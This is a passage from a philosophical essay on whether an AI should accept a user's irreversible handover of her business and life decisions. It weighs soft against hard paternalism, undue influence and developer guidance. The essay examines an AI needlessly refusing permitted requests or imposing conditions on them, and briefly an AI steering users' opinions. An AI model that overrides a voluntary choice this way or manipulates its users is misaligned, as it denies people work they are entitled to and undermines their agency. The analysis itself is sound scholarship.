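On these accounts, the Dana whose wish looks most like the fox's has a fairly strong claim to be choosing voluntarily. She says that making decisions never mattered to her, although her old messages suggest otherwise. Feinberg treats mistakes about one's own values as the person's own, unless they come from something like coercion or false information, so her choice may well be voluntary. The Dana who can't picture coping alone has a weaker claim, even though her values may not have changed at all. The table is based on all three making the full request, including the clause that prevents them from cancelling.

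| Account | Would rather have her evenings | Says deciding never mattered | Can't picture coping alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg | Voluntary if she knows she could have her evenings and still be able to cancel | Probably voluntary if she still wants it after seeing her old messages | Not voluntary enough if she is wrong about what she can do |
| Olsaretti | Voluntary, because she isn't acting for lack of an alternative | Voluntary, for the same reason | Her reliance may be non-voluntary; her surrender is too if she thinks she can't keep the final say |
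| Enoch | Full force unless the company wronged her, and perhaps even then if she knows and endorses the history | Weaker if the company's wrongdoing changed what she cares about | Weaker if the company misled her about her ability |
| Tracing | Her earlier choices don't amount to consent | Same | Same, and she is the least likely to have foreseen her fear |
| Mill | May delegate everything, but nobody should hold her to it | Same | Same |

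## Whether treating the wish as suspect is disguised hard paternalism

If Dana knows the facts, is under no pressure and still wants to hand everything over, Feinberg would call her choice voluntary. An AI that refused her for her own good would then be practising hard paternalism. The AI's defenders might reply that her wish is an adaptive preference, formed by two years of reliance, so the AI is protecting her from a choice that isn't really her own. Dana could fairly ask whether this only describes overruling her in politer terms.

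### The charge

Nearly all preferences adapt to circumstances. People grow fond of the food, weather and work they have, and nobody makes them prove that they would have liked the alternatives less. No one questioned Dana when she got used to running a shop. Anyone who singles out her present wish to hand over more control needs a reason other than the fact that it adapted.

The AI also asks about the history of Dana's wishes only when she wants to give up control. If she asked for all her decisions back, it would return them without asking whether years of shopkeeping had left her unable to imagine another life. This suggests that the real objection is to what she wants, and that the history is an excuse.

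Defending herself may not help Dana, because a critic can interpret every possible reply to fit the suspicion. We therefore learn nothing about her from the suspicion. If she is calm, the critic can say she has stopped noticing what she lost, and if she gets angry, that she is afraid of losing the AI. If she denies having lost any skill, the critic can call that a sign of preference inversion. If she admits the loss and doesn't mind, the critic can say reliance must have changed her values too.

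Finally, the AI may be stretching soft paternalism. Feinberg thought hard paternalism was never justified because every reasonable restriction on choices that concern only the chooser already has a soft justification. Pope (2005), in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, replies that this works only because Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. An AI could do the same by raising its standard for a voluntary choice until Dana's choice fails to meet it, and it would never have to admit that it was overruling her.

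Merely withholding its own help would not excuse the AI. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, imagines Fatima, who is losing her hearing but wants to go to a very loud concert. She can get there only in her friend Rob's car, so he hides his keys. Because the keys are his, he violates no property right of hers, but Groll thinks he still wrongs her. He holds that competent adults have a right that nobody else act only, or overridingly, for their good without their authorisation. If he is right, an AI that turns Dana down purely for her own good does her some wrong, even if she was never entitled to its services.

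### Why this wish and not every other

Defenders of the AI should concede that adaptation alone gives no reason to doubt Dana. Her case differs from most because reliance may have weakened the abilities she needs to judge the arrangement, and the arrangement would stop her from correcting a mistake. Someone who has grown fond of the only town she could afford can still tell whether her roof leaks, and can move if she inherits money.

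People already draw this distinction where no AI is involved. Suppose a man has let his wife manage their money for thirty years, no longer knows what they own, and is content. Most of us would leave him alone. If he wanted to sign everything over to her irrevocably, a careful solicitor would first check that he understood what he was giving up. His contentment has the same origin in both cases, but in the second he could lose much more by being wrong.

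The suspicion also has to rest on evidence about Dana herself. Studies of doctors and of people learning fractions show that reliance can weaken skill, but not that it has weakened hers. They justify asking her a question. To go further, the AI would need more specific evidence, such as records showing that she used to catch errors in the budget and has let several serious ones through this year, though even that might only be because she was busy.

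With these limits, the reply succeeds for the irreversible part of Dana's request but is much weaker for the rest. If she wants the AI to take over her remaining letters and can take them back whenever she likes, her loss of skill is worth mentioning once.

### Wishes to keep control

Omar, who owns the hardware shop next door, does all his own paperwork and says that letters written by AI have no soul, though he has never read one. He first said this when he couldn't afford an AI service, and he still says it now that he can. His wish to keep control looks more like the fox's sour grapes than Dana's wish to hand it over does, and anyone who tests her wish should be willing to test his the same way.

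The same test can still call for different amounts of checking, because some choices are easier to undo:

| Wish | Can the person undo it? | Checking it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Omar wants to do all his own paperwork | Yes, he can try an AI next month | Little |
| Dana wants the AI to do her paperwork | Yes, though she may need practice | Little |
| Omar's father wants to bar anyone from ever managing his money, even if he gets dementia | Probably not, once he is ill | A lot |
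| Dana wants the AI to decide everything, with no way to cancel | No | A lot |

If the AI would check Omar's father as carefully as it would check Dana, it isn't simply objecting to people who give up control. Wishes to keep control usually get less scrutiny because people can usually change their minds later.

This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it is awkward in practice. The AI's developer earns more if Omar becomes a customer, so an AI that probed his reluctance would resemble a salesman, and he would have reason to distrust it. The same standard should apply to both of them, but the AI should be slower to raise the question with Omar.

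### What would lift the suspicion

A suspicion that every answer confirms breaks a rule of probability. Let S mean that Dana's wish depends on her not knowing how much skill she has lost, and let E mean that she keeps the wish after someone tells her. Then:

$$P(S) = P(S\mid E)\,P(E) + P(S\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

The probability the AI now gives S has to equal the average of the probabilities it would give S after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it thinks S is 40% likely. It expects Dana to keep the wish with a probability of 25% if S is true, since people find new reasons for what they want, and 90% if S is false. The probability that she keeps it is then 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 64%. If she does, the AI should lower its probability for S to 0.10/0.64, about 16%. If she drops the wish, it should raise it to 0.30/0.36,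 about 83%. An AI that would end up above 40% either way has made a mistake. By the same rule, an AI that would become more suspicious if Dana got angry has to become less suspicious if she doesn't.

These numbers are useful only if the AI sets them before Dana answers. If it waits, it could easily decide that her answer never meant much. So the AI should tell her in advance what would settle the matter. It might be enough that she can spot a serious error in a set of accounts, or has someone who can; that she knows she could free her evenings without giving up the power to cancel; and that she still wants the arrangement a month later. If she meets those conditions, the AI has to drop this suspicion and may not invent new ones.

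Some people will pass the test even though reliance has distorted their values, and the AI must accept that risk for the test to be a real one. If it accepts the result, it has fully answered the complaint that nothing Dana says could count in her favour. But it hasn't shown that the test is fair, because the AI would both write the test and judge the answers while its developer had money at stake. Someone else should at least judge the answers.

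### How far soft paternalism stretches

In *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (2004), Pope complains that some writers deliberately disguise one kind of paternalism as the other. But he accepts temporary interference to check whether a choice is voluntary, if there is a strong suspicion that it isn't. An AI that pauses to ask Dana what she knows could stay within this limit, as long as the pause ends.

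Arneson offers a way to tell whether a soft reason is the real one. Feinberg discussed laws that require people to wear bright red in the woods during hunting season. He defended them without appealing to hard paternalism, arguing that some walkers would forget the danger, that the public would pay for their hospital treatment, and that hunters who shot someone would suffer too. Arneson imagines a case where none of these reasons applies. Everyone knows the danger, the walkers are insured, and the hunters would not be distressed by shooting someone. He still finds the law sensible, and concludes that preventing harm to the reckless walkers is enough to justify it.

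We can do the same with Dana. Imagine that she has been back in practice for a year, has read the research on deskilling, has talked it over with friends, and still wants an arrangement she can't cancel. If the AI would still refuse her for her own sake, her loss of skill was never its real reason. It would be a hard paternalist, and Pope would want it to admit this so that people could debate its actual reason.

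The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks the line between hard and soft paternalism is unstable. In a review of Hanna's 2018 book *In Our Best Interest*, Cohen describes Hanna's attack on one of Feinberg's examples. Feinberg would not let a state force motorcyclists to wear helmets, but would let it make them take a safety course before deciding whether to wear one. Hanna asks what justifies the course for someone who doesn't want it. If the justification is that it serves her interests, we are already overriding her wishes for her own good. Otherwise, the course wrongly restricts her freedom to decide how much to know before she chooses.

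This is a serious problem for anyone who would make Dana run her shop for three months before the AI will consider her request. She could reply that she wants to decide now, and that three months of bookkeeping would take up the evenings she is trying to save. Hanna's argument shows that finding out whether a choice is voluntary burdens the chooser, though not that a ten-minute conversation is as bad as a permanent refusal. An AI can offer Dana the three months without any paternalism. If it requires them, it is close to hard paternalism, especially if it could have learned nearly as much from a less burdensome check.

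### A standard taken from Dana's own values

Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, thinks it also matters whose values the paternalist uses. He describes Mr. R., a rider left paralysed and dependent on a ventilator by a fall. A few days later, with his mind clear, Mr. R. asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse, because the shock has cut Mr. R. off from his long-held values.

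Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism, because the intern measures Mr. R.'s choice against Mr. R.'s own values. These might be his most settled past values, or the values he would hold if he imagined his future more fully or made his present values consistent. Ben-Moshe also requires that Mr. R. could come to accept this standard by thinking it through, without anything like a religious conversion. By contrast, a doctor who gave blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society considers the patient's religion mistaken would be an external paternalist.

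Dana's old messages, in which she fought over ovens and rotas, might be evidence of her settled values. Her present wishes might also conflict with each other. If she wants the AI to decide everything but insists that it must never dismiss the loyal assistant, she hasn't given up the decision she cares about most. Someone could point this out using only her own statements.

Ben-Moshe argues that internal paternalism can count as soft if we widen the usual conception slightly. He admits that Mr. R. is competent and suffers from none of the distortions on Feinberg's list, so on the usual conception the intern's paternalism would be hard. Pope objects to this kind of stretching, although Ben-Moshe does it openly. Dana can reasonably object that the AI would still be refusing her, whichever of her earlier statements it quoted.

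Ben-Moshe also argues that if Mr. R. still wants to die after talking through his situation over an extended period, his doctors should concede that he may mean it. If they keep insisting that they know his true self, they may be mistaken or the claim may be "mere bluff". Mr. R. made his request within days of the accident, whereas Dana has lived with her new situation for two years, so the AI may soon have to concede the same about her. Ben-Moshe wants doctors to know the patient well or consult someone who does, guard against projecting their own values, and keep explaining themselves to people who can hold them to account. The AI has two years of records about Dana, but unless someone arranges outside review, it is accountable only to its developer.

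### Nussbaum's test

Nussbaum's test can't meet most of these conditions. It treats Omar and Dana differently by design, because it discounts only wishes to go without control. It requires no evidence about how Dana came to want the arrangement. Nothing she could learn or prove would remove the suspicion, since she would still be asking to give up the same capability.

An AI that refused a fully voluntary request on this ground, for Dana's own good, would be a hard paternalist, but an open one. Nussbaum argues publicly for her list, so people who disagree know what they are disagreeing with, as Pope asks. But she meant the list to guide a country's basic principles, so using it to refuse a shop owner's request goes further than she does.

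The list could instead be used only to identify which requests are serious enough for the AI to check, with the check itself being a test that Dana can pass. The AI would check a request that meant losing control over her whole life, but not one that meant losing the ability to add up her takings. The list would then no longer determine what she may choose, and people who reject Nussbaum's view of a dignified life could still agree that the loss is large enough to ask about.

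### Those who accept hard paternalism

Some philosophers would advise the AI to stop denying that treating the wish as suspect is hard paternalism. Arneson thinks Feinberg puts too much weight on whether a choice is voluntary. Depending on luck, a person can have a wonderful life without ever choosing very voluntarily, or make a series of highly voluntary choices that all end in disaster. He also points out that people differ in how well they choose, mostly through no fault of their own. A ban on hard paternalism does almost no harm to good choosers, but it denies bad choosers, who tend to be worse off already, help that might have improved their lives.

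Shafer-Landau is more hesitant in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005). Feinberg's case once convinced him, and he says his growing doubts make him uneasy because he still has strong liberal instincts. Hanna goes furthest, holding that advancing a person's interests always counts in favour of an intervention, and that we may intervene whenever doing so is best for her overall and wrongs nobody else. Feinberg himself moved a little in this direction. Pope's *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2002) reports that by the end of his four-volume work, Feinberg had conceded that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though they rarely, if ever, outweigh the reasons against intervening.

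These views don't clearly support refusing Dana. If the AI would run her life better than she does, her own good is a reason to grant her request. On Hanna's principle, it might even be a reason for the AI to take over without being asked. Arneson would probably resist that, because he counts autonomy as a large part of a good life. But Dana would have to trust the AI to weigh her autonomy against her welfare correctly, and she should hesitate to give irreversible control to an AI that would overrule her for her own good.

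Pope defends hard paternalism only under seven conditions. The harm must be significant, and the person's interest in the restricted conduct must be weak or irrational. The restriction must be likely to work, prevent more harm than it causes, and go no further than necessary. There must be no morally better alternative that restricts the person less. Finally, there must be strong evidence that the other six conditions hold. Refusing Dana outright fails several of these. Nobody has watched people live under such an arrangement for ten years, so the evidence of harm is thin. The AI could first explain the risks and offer her a version that she can cancel. She may also go to another company, and then the refusal won't protect her.

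Cohen replies to Hanna on behalf of people who want to make their own mistakes. Such a person doesn't want to fail, but she would rather risk failing by her own decision than have someone else prevent it, and Cohen thinks that is a reasonable view of a good life. Dana is an odd example, because she wants to use this freedom once and then give it up, but the argument still covers the decision she is making now.

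### What suspicion implies about a person

Dana may feel insulted even if the AI asks its questions fairly and accepts her answers. Cholbi (2016) explains why in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*. He thinks paternalism is wrong because the paternalist intrudes on another person's capacity to choose and so treats her as less competent to run her own life. It can still be justified if it does enough good, but how much is enough depends on which part of that capacity it intrudes on.

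Cholbi distinguishes three powers: recognising that something is worth considering, deciding which of the recognised options to pursue, and carrying out the decision. His example is a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink. She could keep him from ever finding out that alcohol has appeal. She could lie to him about its dangers. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide a message inviting him to a bar. Cholbi thinks the first is the worst because it shows the deepest mistrust and shapes everything the son decides afterwards, while the last at least serves a goal he chose.

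An AI could intrude on Dana in similar ways. If it never let her learn that irreversible arrangements exist, it would interfere with what she can consider. If it exaggerated the risks, it would distort her decision. If it freed her evenings but left out the clause against cancelling, it might only be changing how she reaches her goal, provided that free evenings are her goal. If she wants the finality for its own sake, leaving out the clause overrides her goal.

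Cholbi accepts that people's judgement is often poor, but thinks respect requires us to set aside some of the evidence for this, much as judges set aside hearsay. If someone is minimally competent, we should treat her decisions as her own. This is difficult for the AI, which may know from its records exactly how badly Dana now reads a contract. But telling her something she doesn't know shows little mistrust, just as warning a walker that a bridge is out doesn't imply that he is a fool. Suggesting that reliance has corrupted her values is far more insulting, so the AI needs much stronger evidence to act on that suspicion than to mention a fact.

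In Cholbi's view, reasoning with someone usually avoids paternalism because it lets her judge for herself. It can still be disrespectful if the tone or timing is wrong, for example if someone overwhelms her with reasons while pressing her to decide quickly. An AI that repeated its warnings every time Dana opened her accounts would seem to be persuading her, but it would mainly be wearing her down.

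### When the recipient helped to form the wish

So far, the AI's reasons for doubt have concerned Dana's good or the quality of her choice. Another reason is that the party receiving control helped form her wish to give it up. English courts have dealt with a similar problem for centuries as undue influence.

In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), Mary Allcard had joined a Protestant sisterhood led by Miss Skinner, its superior. She took vows of poverty and obedience, and the rules forbade sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. She gave Miss Skinner almost all her property for the sisterhood. About six years after leaving, she sued for what was left. The Court of Appeal held that Allcard could have recovered the property if she had acted sooner, because she had made the gifts under a powerful influence and without independent advice. It did not find that Miss Skinner had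 acted dishonestly or kept the money for herself. Two of the three judges thought Allcard had waited too long to sue.

Lord Justice Lindley said the rule was meant to save people from "being victimised by other people", not from "the consequences of their own folly". He added that a small gift raises no suspicion, but the recipient has to justify a gift that is too large to explain by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives.

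The House of Lords restated the law of undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), which dealt mainly with wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Courts normally presume undue influence if someone placed trust and confidence in another person, particularly over her finances, and then entered a transaction that calls for an explanation. The other side must then produce evidence that she acted freely. Courts do not take influence for granted between husband and wife, as they do in relationships such as those of solicitor and client or doctor and patient. Even in those relationships, the transaction must call for an explanation.

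Independent advice is the usual way to rebut the presumption, but it can fail because a person can understand exactly what she is doing and still act under someone's influence. The worse the transaction is for her, the more convincing the explanation has to be. The Lords also told banks how to protect themselves in future. A solicitor should meet the wife without her husband, explain the risks in plain language and make clear that the decision is hers. The solicitor doesn't have to think the loan wise, and in nearly every case the procedure leaves the choice with the wife.

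Dana's case fits this pattern fairly well. She has trusted the AI with her finances for two years. Her wish to delegate needs little explanation, since anyone might want free evenings, but her wish to give up the power to cancel does need explaining. A presumption modelled on the law would therefore apply only to that clause. It would not require proof that the AI or its developer had done anything wrong, just as the judges did not need to find Miss Skinner dishonest. Dana could rebut it by talking to an adviser whom the AI had neither chosen nor briefed. No rule forbids her to seek outside advice, but if she has got used to asking the AI about everything, she may be nearly as cut off from such advice as Allcard was.

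An AI that declines control on this ground isn't necessarily acting for Dana's good. A judge steps down from her brother's case, even if she would decide it fairly, because she shouldn't be the one to decide it. Similarly, the AI's reason would still apply if the arrangement would be good for Dana. It would not apply if Dana wanted to hand control to a sister who had played no part in her wish, even if the sister would run the shop badly. A paternalist would accept control in the first case and object in the second. The refusal also avoids the wrong that Groll finds in Rob's hiding his keys, as long as Dana's good isn't the AI's overriding motive.

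The separation is imperfect. We worry about people becoming victims partly because it is bad for them, and lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine targets exploitation or impaired consent. If it targets impaired consent, refusing Dana is closer to soft paternalism. The AI would still have a reason to avoid profiting its developer through influence that nobody has checked, and it can act on that reason without concluding that her judgement is impaired.

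The analogy is weaker in other respects. Allcard gave away her property, whereas Dana would keep her shop and its profits. The AI gains nothing it could spend, so Miss Skinner's natural counterpart is the developer, which gains a customer who can't leave. A company with millions of customers doesn't know each of them as a mother superior knows her sisters, and courts don't presume undue influence merely because a customer trusts a firm. But few firms handle a customer's budgets, staff letters and household decisions every day for two years.

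A court usually hears these cases after the property has been transferred and can order the recipient to return it. An AI has to respond before anything has happened, and may turn away someone who was acting freely. But Dana's arrangement is meant to rule out later correction, so checking beforehand matters more.

The analogy is weakest if Dana takes her request to a company whose AI she has never used, because that company did nothing to form her wish. In *Etridge*, the banks had to take care even though the influence came from the husbands, but those husbands benefited from their wives' guarantees. Dana's old provider would gain nothing from her move. The new company would have to find out whether her choice was voluntary and, if it was, admit that it was refusing her for her own good.

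## What an AI can do when it suspects the wish

An AI that doubts whether Dana's wish is voluntary has several options besides refusing it, and most of them are less intrusive. The table lists seven responses, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Response | What it could reveal about the wish | What it costs Dana | Paternalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do everything she asks | Nothing she could still act on | Nothing now, perhaps a lot later | Neither kind |
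| Tell her what she has stopped doing | Whether she keeps the wish once she knows | A few minutes | Neither kind |
| Ask what she would miss | Which decisions she still cares about | A few minutes and some patience | Neither, if she needn't answer |
| Propose a trial of deciding unaided | Whether the wish survives practice | Evenings, and some bad deals | Neither as an offer; close to hard as a condition |
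| Take over in stages she can reverse | What she takes back | Little, though her skill may keep fading | Neither kind |
| Decline only the irreversible part | Whether she wants finality for its own sake | The finality | Depends on the reason |
| Refuse to take on anything more | Almost nothing | Free evenings | Hard, if her choice is voluntary |

### What developers tell their models

Askell and colleagues list five things for Claude to consider when someone asks for help: what she wants right now, her deeper goals, her unstated standards, her autonomy and her wellbeing. Respecting her autonomy means respecting her right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may say so but should then try to fix it the way she wants. For her wellbeing, Claude should give weight to her long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic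 or dishonest". If she says her boss will fire her unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to mention it.

The bug example applies well to most of what Dana asks. Claude could voice a doubt about taking over her letters and then write them. The example applies poorly to the clause against cancelling, because a programmer who dislikes a fix can undo it the next morning, whereas the clause is meant to stop Dana from cancelling. The list also treats autonomy and wellbeing as separate considerations to balance, and no item on it covers a case where the AI's help may have shaped the wish that Dana's autonomy gives it reason to respect. The constitution's rule about reliance comes closer, but it leaves open what Claude should do about a wish to give up authority.

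OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the rules it publishes for its own models, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency, one of the five values, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By that definition, a model could respect Dana's choice and still fail to support her agency if doing so made her less able to choose for herself later.

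*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. A model may consider how a user would respond to facts she has overlooked or to more time to think, and may raise these with her. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. An OpenAI model could therefore tell Dana how much she has stopped doing, but it couldn't refuse her request merely because it expected her to change her mind.

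OpenAI's example of someone who might regret sending an angry email is an easy case, because the person will probably have calmed down by morning. Dana would need months of practice to get back to her old state, and nobody can be sure what she would want then. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The passages he quotes don't deal with a wish that the model's own help has produced.

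OpenAI has addressed emotional reliance, which it defines as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Search Engine Journal reports that an October 2025 update trained ChatGPT to recognise when someone treats it as a primary source of emotional support and to encourage contact with other people. This definition would not cover Dana if she had plenty of friends and no attachment to her AI but was unable to read her own accounts.

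Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI in September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing industry concern about keeping future AI under human control. That aim alone doesn't determine what a model should do when a person wants to give control away, or whether Dana has to hold that control or Microsoft could.

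### Complying, telling and asking

The AI should simply agree to much of what Dana wants. If she asks it to write the rest of her letters, it can start today, and she can go back to writing them herself next week. Granting the whole request is riskier, because she couldn't undo it if she later found that the wish had been a mistake.

The AI could begin by telling Dana how her editing has changed. It might write, "Until last spring you changed about half the letters I drafted for your staff. Since August you haven't changed any. My drafts may have improved, or you may have stopped reading them closely." Suppose Dana replies that the letters are fine, so she only skims them. The AI could then offer a ten-minute check, saying, "One of these three drafts promises a pay rise you can't afford. Would you like to see if you can spot it?" Dana would learn whether she still has a skill she needs for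 supervising the letters. If she misses the mistake, she may change her mind about handing over more control.

The AI should keep this short. Margondai and colleagues describe their earlier model, in which explanations meant to protect people's control take up their attention and leave them feeling less in control. One relevant fact will probably help Dana more than a summary of the research on deskilling.

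Often the AI will have no such records, perhaps because Dana changed provider last month. Even when it has them, it needs to be open about using them. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's new rules cover how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what a user wants. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should not generalise too far from this history or let it override the details of a request, and should work it in silently or naturally when possible. The AI can silently apply its memory that Dana likes short letters. But if it relies on her records to doubt her wish, it should tell her so that she can correct any mistakes, since her sister might have been the one who edited those early letters.

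An AI with no records of Dana's work can ask her when she last did it herself and how it went. If she would rather not answer, the AI has no evidence that she has lost any skill. But it can still tell from her request that she wants an arrangement she can't cancel.

The AI could also ask, "Which decision would you regret not making yourself?" Dana might say at once that nobody else should decide what happens to the slow but loyal assistant. She would then have found a decision she wants to keep, and the AI would know she doesn't really want to hand over everything.

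However, the question suggests that Dana ought to be sorry about something. In the experiment with biased writing assistants, people's opinions moved towards the assistant's, often without their noticing. A worried AI could steer Dana back towards control in the same way. It would help if the AI also asked which decisions she would be glad never to make again, asked both questions before offering an opinion, and accepted "none" as an answer. A developer could check for steering by varying the order of the questions among users. If the order changed many people's answers, those answers would be poor evidence of what they wanted. Asking nothing isn't neutral either, since two years of smooth service may already have shaped what Dana wants.

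### A trial, and whether practice helps

Dana would learn more from deciding unaided for a few months than from any conversation, though it would take up her evenings and probably cost her some money. Margondai and colleagues propose a "recovery mechanism" for this kind of return to control. When the person chooses, the AI stops supplying information, gives her a quiet period to think for herself, and returns full authority to decide.

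They warn that quiet can restore someone's attention without restoring her competence, which takes sustained practice. After one evening without the AI, Dana might feel in charge of a supply contract and still not see what is wrong with it. So they think the developer, among others, should share responsibility for her decisions with her until she has shown that her ability is back. Dana would fare better this way than under the tracing argument, where she would have to pay for any expensive flour she bought while relearning.

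A lighter design lets Dana keep the AI's help. In what Margondai and colleagues call a prediction-first design, a doctor commits to a preliminary diagnosis before seeing the system's, then sees where the two differ. Dana's AI could ask, "What would you pay for this flour?" before giving its own figure. She might say £19 a sack, then learn that the AI would offer £16 because wheat has got cheaper since June. Answering takes her a minute. After twenty contracts, she would have a record of her judgement alongside the AI's, which would be better evidence of her skill than her memory.

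A 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Margondai and colleagues, tested similar designs, which made people engage with a problem before or while they saw an AI's recommendation. These people relied significantly less on the AI's wrong suggestions, but found the work more effortful and liked it less. The study measured reliance within a session, and Margondai and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that any intervention prevents lasting loss of skill. The mathematics tutor that gave hints instead of answers did less harm than the unrestricted one, but its users were students learning a subject. An AI that proposes practice to Dana therefore can't promise her that it will work.

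Huang and Vishnoi used their model to study what might keep people from sliding into full reliance on AI, but they tested none of it on people. One of their interventions makes a person cut back on AI faster whenever she outperforms it. This would not help Leo, who ended up delegating almost everything, since his skill never reached the AI's and he never outperformed it. Dana is in much the same position, because her AI gets better prices than she does.

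Adding a cost to delegation would work better for Leo. The cost could come from an extra step before delegating, or from a scheme that rewards practice. If λ is the size of the cost, he adjusts his reliance as if the AI's skill were θ̂ₐ and not its real skill, θₐ:

$$(1-\hat{\theta}_a)^2 = (1-\theta_a)^2 + \lambda$$

Leo's AI had a skill of 0.5, so its loss was 0.25. Adding friction of 0.11 raises the apparent loss to 0.36, which makes the AI look to him as if its skill were 0.4, no better than his own. His delegation threshold rises from about 24% to 43%. He starts at 30%, which is now below the threshold, so he climbs to full skill. But if the AI's skill were 0.8, it would take friction of 0.32, nearly three times as much, to make it look equally unattractive. Friction that is strong enough now could therefore be too weak once the AI improves.

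Huang and Vishnoi also model a penalty for AI-written work that a teacher detects, but nobody grades Dana's letters. It matters who makes it harder for her to delegate. She may ask her AI to make her name a price first, much as people ask friends to stop them smoking. A company that secretly slowed its product for her own good would be interfering without her consent, which would be hard paternalism if her choice to delegate was voluntary.

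Some disabled people can make their own decisions only with help from AI. Farid, a blind café owner, uses an AI to read him his invoices and fill in forms. Taking it away for three months could force the café to close, and would not show whether he wanted to give up control. A fairer trial would leave the reading and typing to the AI and ask him only to decide. Even that would be too much for a woman whose brain injury makes deciding exhausting. A month of decisions could make her ill and only confirm what she said at the start.

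The AI usually can't tell who is in this position, and it shouldn't demand medical details to find out. So it should offer the trial, let anyone decline without giving a reason, and not treat refusal as a sign of dependence.

### A handover that Dana can reverse

If Dana turns down the trial, the AI can still take over in stages. It might say, "I'll do all the ordering from Monday. On the first of each month I'll send you a page on what I decided and what went wrong. You can take any of it back by replying." It could then take on the household bills, and later the remaining letters, while leaving the decision about the assistant to her.

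Buijsman and colleagues recommend carefully specifying an AI's role in this way, along with what they call defeater mechanisms. In philosophy, a defeater is a reason to give up an otherwise justified belief. Dana's AI could supply one by telling her that it has never dealt with a certain supplier, so she should look at that contract herself.

This isn't paternalism, because Dana agrees to every stage. The decisions she takes back will show which ones matter to her. If she takes none back, she may be content or may have stopped checking. The AI could therefore ask her once a year whether to renew the larger stages, and leave the arrangement for flour as it is until she says otherwise.

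This resembles how Dana came to want the arrangement, so the AI should wait for her to ask for the next stage rather than suggest it.

Keeping a small share of the work may not preserve her skill either. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone who always delegates the same share p ends up with a skill of (1−p)/(1−p+Δp), where Δ is the strength of decay. With Δ at its default value of 2, Dana would end up with a skill of 0.33 if she made half the calls herself, and 0.11 if she made one in five. These numbers are only illustrative, but staging seems to protect her authority better than her skill. She might still need an outside accountant to tell her when to use that authority.

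### Declining the clause, or declining everything

Dana may accept the stages and still want the clause that stops her from cancelling. The AI could reply, "I'll run all of it for as long as you like, but I won't agree to ignore you if you change your mind. What would go wrong if you could cancel?" If she says she would meddle, she could lock herself out for a month at a time. If she says she just wants it to be final, the AI has learned that finality is part of her goal and that she will lose something she values if it declines the clause.

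The AI's reason for declining the clause determines whether it is being paternalistic. It is soft paternalism if the AI is waiting to find out whether Dana understands the clause, and hard paternalism if it knows she does and declines for her own good. It is neither if the AI declines because its developer would benefit from a wish the AI helped to form, as in cases of undue influence.

Developers have another reason for wanting an AI to decline, which applies even to people who have lost no skill. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to undermine people who are properly acting as a check on it, for instance by telling it to stop. They argue that training is imperfect, so any version of the model could have harmful values or mistaken views. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also requires its models to support correction and shutdown. On this reasoning, an AI should turn down the clause even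 if Omar, who has never used an AI, asks for it.

This reason has limits because Askell and colleagues are mainly concerned with oversight by people with the standing to provide it, and they note that supporting it doesn't mean doing whatever an individual user says. If Dana couldn't cancel, Anthropic could still correct or withdraw the model. But Dana is far more likely than Anthropic to notice that the AI has started treating her staff unkindly.

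We have assumed that the staff would fare as well under the AI's decisions as under Dana's. A developer that isn't sure of its model can't assume that, so it may decline the clause partly to protect the staff. If it declines only to protect Dana from a faulty AI, it is still acting for her own good.

The AI should also warn her that the clause may not do what she wants. The AI can't promise that its developer will still exist in 2040 or still be running a model she would trust.

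If the AI refused to take on anything more, it would learn very little from Dana's reaction, since she might get angry because she depends on it or because it is being unreasonable. She would also lose the evenings she could have had under an arrangement she could cancel. Askell and colleagues warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. A refusal is easier to defend if someone seems to be in crisis, like the people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Declining to take over such a person's life until she has talked to someone would be soft paternalism, and the AI should help her find someone to talk to.

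Dana might also respond to a refusal by switching providers. The people in the 2021 study disliked the designs that made them think harder, so a developer that uses such designs risks losing customers to one that doesn't. The new provider's AI might accept the clause, and it would have no record of the letters she used to correct. If the first AI refused only for Dana's good, its refusal would then have failed, because she would be less protected than before.

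The reasons about influence and faulty models don't depend on what other companies do, because they concern what an AI should agree to. A pharmacist who won't sell a drug without a prescription isn't mistaken because a shop down the road will. But the risk of losing Dana is a reason to refuse her as little as possible. She is more likely to stay with an AI that asks her a question or two and then agrees to everything except the clause. If she accepts those terms, the AI should not raise the subject again before the next review unless she does.
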